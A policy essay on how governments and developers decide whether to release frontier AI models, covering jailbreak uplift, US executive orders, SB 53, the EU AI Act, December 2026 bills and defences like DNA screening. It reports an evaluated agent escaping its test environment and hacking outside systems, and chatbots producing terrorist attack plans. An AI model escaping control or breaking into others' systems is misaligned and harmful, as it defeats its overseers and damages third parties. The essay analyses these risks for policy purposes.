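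Some early evidence fits this picture. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she describes its use in combat and daily operations. Interviews like these can reveal misuse that no company has noticed, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI helped, since former fighters can't know how the same operations would have gone without it.

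Juelich also cites tests by the US Government Accountability Office, reported in November 2026, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. These results are evidence that safeguards against conventional attacks are weak. To test for uplift, investigators would need a comparison group with only internet access, as in RAND's 2024 exercise.

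Severity can also be estimated before an attack happens. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers know how to estimate what an event would cost, but they have no special knowledge of how much a chatbot helps an attacker, so their figures would be more useful for judging the damage than its likelihood.

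*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) tentatively suggests that the same government capabilities would be useful in many different AI crises. If so, officials could start building them without first agreeing on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. Even if this result holds, it would apply more readily to emergency planning than to release decisions, where someone still has to choose between a developer's interests and the public's safety.

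For those decisions, developers and their critics could agree on what each result would mean before a trial begins. If the trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success, for instance, the developer could relax the safeguards aimed at novices. If it clearly showed such an increase, the safeguards would remain and critics would stop describing the hazard as hypothetical. If the result was unclear, the safeguards would remain for a fixed period, long enough to run a larger trial, and would lapse if nobody ran it.

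## What release checks in law and practice test for

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own precautions in 2025, and nobody outside the companies had to approve them. Governments have since begun to build their own checks. A government can choose which models to check by the computing power or money that went into them, by what they can do in tests, or by how easily people get past their safeguards. It also has to decide who does the checking and whether anyone can stop a release. The objection that a jailbreak is harmless without uplift is strongest against a government that restricts a model merely because its safeguards are weak. One reported American decision in 2026 came close to that, but most schemes governments have adopted or proposed use other criteria.

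### How hacking changed American policy

For months, Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and concentrated on overriding state AI safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in their stance to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and what he calls its unprecedented cyber capabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to show powerful new models to the government before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary, and Roll Call's headline about the order called them "cyber reviews".

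An accident in July added to the pressure. An agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to the model host Hugging Face. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation.

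Campaigners and legislators have since cited such incidents far more than jailbreaks. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They gave the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as their reasons (ARI, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the December bills, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

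The July accident fits neither side of the dispute about jailbreaks. Nobody bypassed a refusal, and no malicious user gained any uplift. It also happened before release, so a check just before launch would have come too late. Anyone who wants assessors to test models with the safeguards off, as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute do, also has to make sure the model can't escape the test.

Legislators are still concerned about biology. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in September that he was working with colleagues on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. But by then the evidence on hacking included a model with striking abilities, identifiable victims and an accident that its developer admitted. The public evidence on biology consisted of trials, benchmark scores and cases of uncertain purpose, so it isn't surprising that the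 government acted on hacking first.

### A voluntary system that may work like a licence

The administration finished its framework for the reviews in August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of its contents. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. It remained unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a company that takes part can also share its models with foreign governments.

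The secrecy matters for the dispute about marginal risk because, without the text, outsiders can't check whether the government compares a model with a search engine, with rival models or with nothing. A developer that thinks its model adds no danger can't know what evidence would prove it, and critics can't know whether reviewers treat a successful jailbreak as a sign of hazard.

People also disagree about whether the system is voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the June order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing before release. In July, however, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House called participation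 "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Similarly, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The White House has a good legal point if a company can refuse the review and release its model without penalty. But if the government approves the list of customers, it can restrict a release, and that makes the check a gate. The evidence that the government has this power is weaker than the phrase "de facto licensing" suggests. CNBC's report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the framework that could settle the question is secret.

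The government can also pressure developers through older laws. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. This decision comes closest to treating a jailbreak as grounds for restricting a model. The account comes from one small news site, so it is weaker evidence than a published order.

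Even if Mills is right, the objection doesn't show that the decision was a mistake. Officials had been alarmed by what Mythos could do, so the department was not dealing with a harmless model with poor refusals. The objection would succeed if the model were no better at hacking than the open models that foreign attackers can already download. However, an export licence is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because it does nothing about attackers inside the United States.

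On 29 September, President Trump signed a separate safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which describes the accord as nonbinding and reports that the parties agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

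Faisal notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. Outside auditors could still learn a lot, since they may see models and internal records that the public won't. But if an auditor thinks a model is too dangerous to release, the accord doesn't legally require the company to heed the warning.

### Laws that require a plan

In 2023, OpenAI supported licences for powerful models, much as Anderljung and colleagues did for the riskiest ones. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, political support for such ideas then weakened, while a consensus began to form around a milder rule. Under that rule, a developer writes and publishes a safety framework, which is its own plan for finding and managing severe risks.

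California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whom state laws define partly by revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

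Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own tests, and no official has to approve the results before a release. In 2024, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (*SB 53 APCP Analysis*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

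The objection about jailbreaks is weak against a law like SB 53. The law's computing threshold will cover some harmless models, but their developers only have to explain how they looked for danger and what they found.

California's legislators also wrote a version of the objection into law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A jailbroken chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, however easily people jailbroke it. But a developer can't excuse its product by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same answer. That prevents some of the gradual increase in risk that can occur when developers compare their models with competitors'. The exclusion covers only information, so it is less clear how it would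 apply to a model that corrects a novice's mistakes during an experiment, which no textbook does.

The European Union's AI Act also starts from computing power, but it gives regulators more power to act. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to assess such a model before putting it on the European market, covering risks that include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Under the Act, the European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need a licence before release.

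### The bills of December 2026

The main American bills would give the federal government a comparable power. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The bills differ in how much a developer must do before release and in who tests the model.

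| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| **Who tests the model** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **What a release requires** | Approval for each advanced model | Compliance with safety standards that the government sets | No binding federal safety standard |

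MONITOR comes closest to the strictest option in the 2023 white paper, because it would bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without permission. Under the other two bills, the government would have to step in to stop a release. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because if the regulator does nothing, the model could be released under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR.

Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, so the tests could come early enough to matter in a case like OpenAI's July accident. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. With these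 powers, CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. None of these provisions depends on what a jailbreak exposes, so the objection doesn't apply to them, though a sceptic could fairly ask for separate evidence that such limits are necessary.

The sponsors of SAFE AI describe its power to stop a release more narrowly, as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This power would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months.

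None of these bills is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which probably improves the chances of a strict law, although President Trump could veto it.

Other proposals are competing with these three. In September, negotiators led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block certain unsafe models and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the December bills, this draft would have overridden state AI laws.

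### How much danger, and who decides

A power to block models needs a definition of the danger that justifies using it. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

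Because of the word "materially", a developer can argue that its model did not materially contribute to an attack if it gave the attacker only information that a search engine would have provided. The definition doesn't specify what to compare the model with, so a regulator or a court would have to choose between a search engine and the other AI models available, and the outcome could depend on that choice.

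Anthropic has proposed a stricter test for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to legislators and Politico obtained. Its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage resemble FRONTIER's, but the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department.

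Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The word "imminent" is the main reason to take his criticism seriously. Before a release, the best evidence about biology is likely to be a benchmark score, a set of graded protocols or a trial with a wide margin of error. Such evidence can show that a model would help an attacker, but it can hardly show that an attack is about to happen. Anthropic could answer that a government might misuse the power to block products on weaker evidence, and that the company's draft would still make outside evaluation routine. A spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

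*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes several levels of AI hazard instead of a single threshold. Government agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires, much as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A successful jailbreak of a model at the lowest level would then have no consequences, but the same jailbreak at the highest level could show that the developer had failed to provide the required safeguards.

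Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has outlined a similar division. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants continuous testing of frontier models, with closer review of those that show dangerous capabilities. Every model above some size would have to be tested, and only the results could justify stricter treatment. Someone who accepts the objection about jailbreaks has little reason other than cost to oppose that.

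The cost depends partly on who runs the tests. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested that government specialists should run the tests on biological and nuclear weapons, which require national security expertise, while private testers could examine whether AI agents deceive the people using them. Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for repeat business might still be reluctant to disappoint a client.

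The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. But it warns that a compulsory check is limited by CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI had too few staff, it would have to approve models without adequate testing or delay them for reasons unrelated to their danger.

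### Defences outside the model

Many critics of release checks would put more effort into stopping attacks by people who already have a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the main defences belong at the targets of attacks. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Bommasani call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. This approach has a clear advantage over refusals because it also works against people who use open-weight models.

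*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August that proposes nine measures against biological attacks. Some would control access to the most easily misused biological data and software, while others would make it harder to get materials or easier to notice suspicious activity. The report also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that hospitals and health agencies can contain quickly. This reasoning is plausible for attackers with a limited political aim, but much less so for a doomsday cult.

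DNA screening is the most familiar of these defences. Suppliers can check the customer's identity as well as the order, and a good system stops an attacker whether the advice came from a jailbroken model, an open model or a library. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. As before, 100 people attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success using the baseline and 2% with a model's full help.

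| Defence | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Weak safeguards (90% of attackers get past them), no screening | 1.9 |
| Strong safeguards (10% get past them), no screening | 1.1 |
| Weak safeguards, with screening that halves everyone's chance | 0.95 |
| Weak safeguards, with screening that halves the chance only of those without the model's help | 1.85 |

In the third row, screening does more good than a very large improvement in the model's safeguards, because it also stops people who would have succeeded without AI. This is the best argument for spending money on protections outside the model.

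The last row shows that if the model can help people get round the screening, the defence achieves almost nothing. The screening also makes the model more valuable to attackers, since the difference between having its help and not having it grows from 1 percentage point to 1.5. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards suggest that this is plausible, even if they overstate the threat. Screening companies therefore need to know what new models can do, ideally before attackers have them, and a developer can tell them only if somebody has tested the model.

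External defences also have drawbacks. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that much biological data is freely available because scientists use it "for discovery and saving lives", and that legitimate researchers should keep access through a tiered system. Restricting the data too broadly would slow medical research, much as an overcautious filter does. The companies that create a risk also don't necessarily pay for these defences, since developers bear much of the cost of a release check but DNA suppliers, hospitals and taxpayers pay for most external defences.

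Guerra argues for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches", and RAND's list is not an argument for leaving models unchecked. Narayanan and Kapoor also support testing, and they disagree with supporters of a gate mostly about what should follow from a bad result. They would warn defenders, while supporters of a gate would also let someone delay the release until defenders were ready.

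Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, answers those who think release checks go too far by saying that no American policy requires any assessment of biological risk. This was still true of federal policy in early December 2026. The reviews under the June order are voluntary and focus on hacking, the September accord has no penalties, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills.

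The claim is too broad if it includes US states. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must explain how they assess such risks and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. But a developer can choose an easy test, report the result accurately and release the model the same day.
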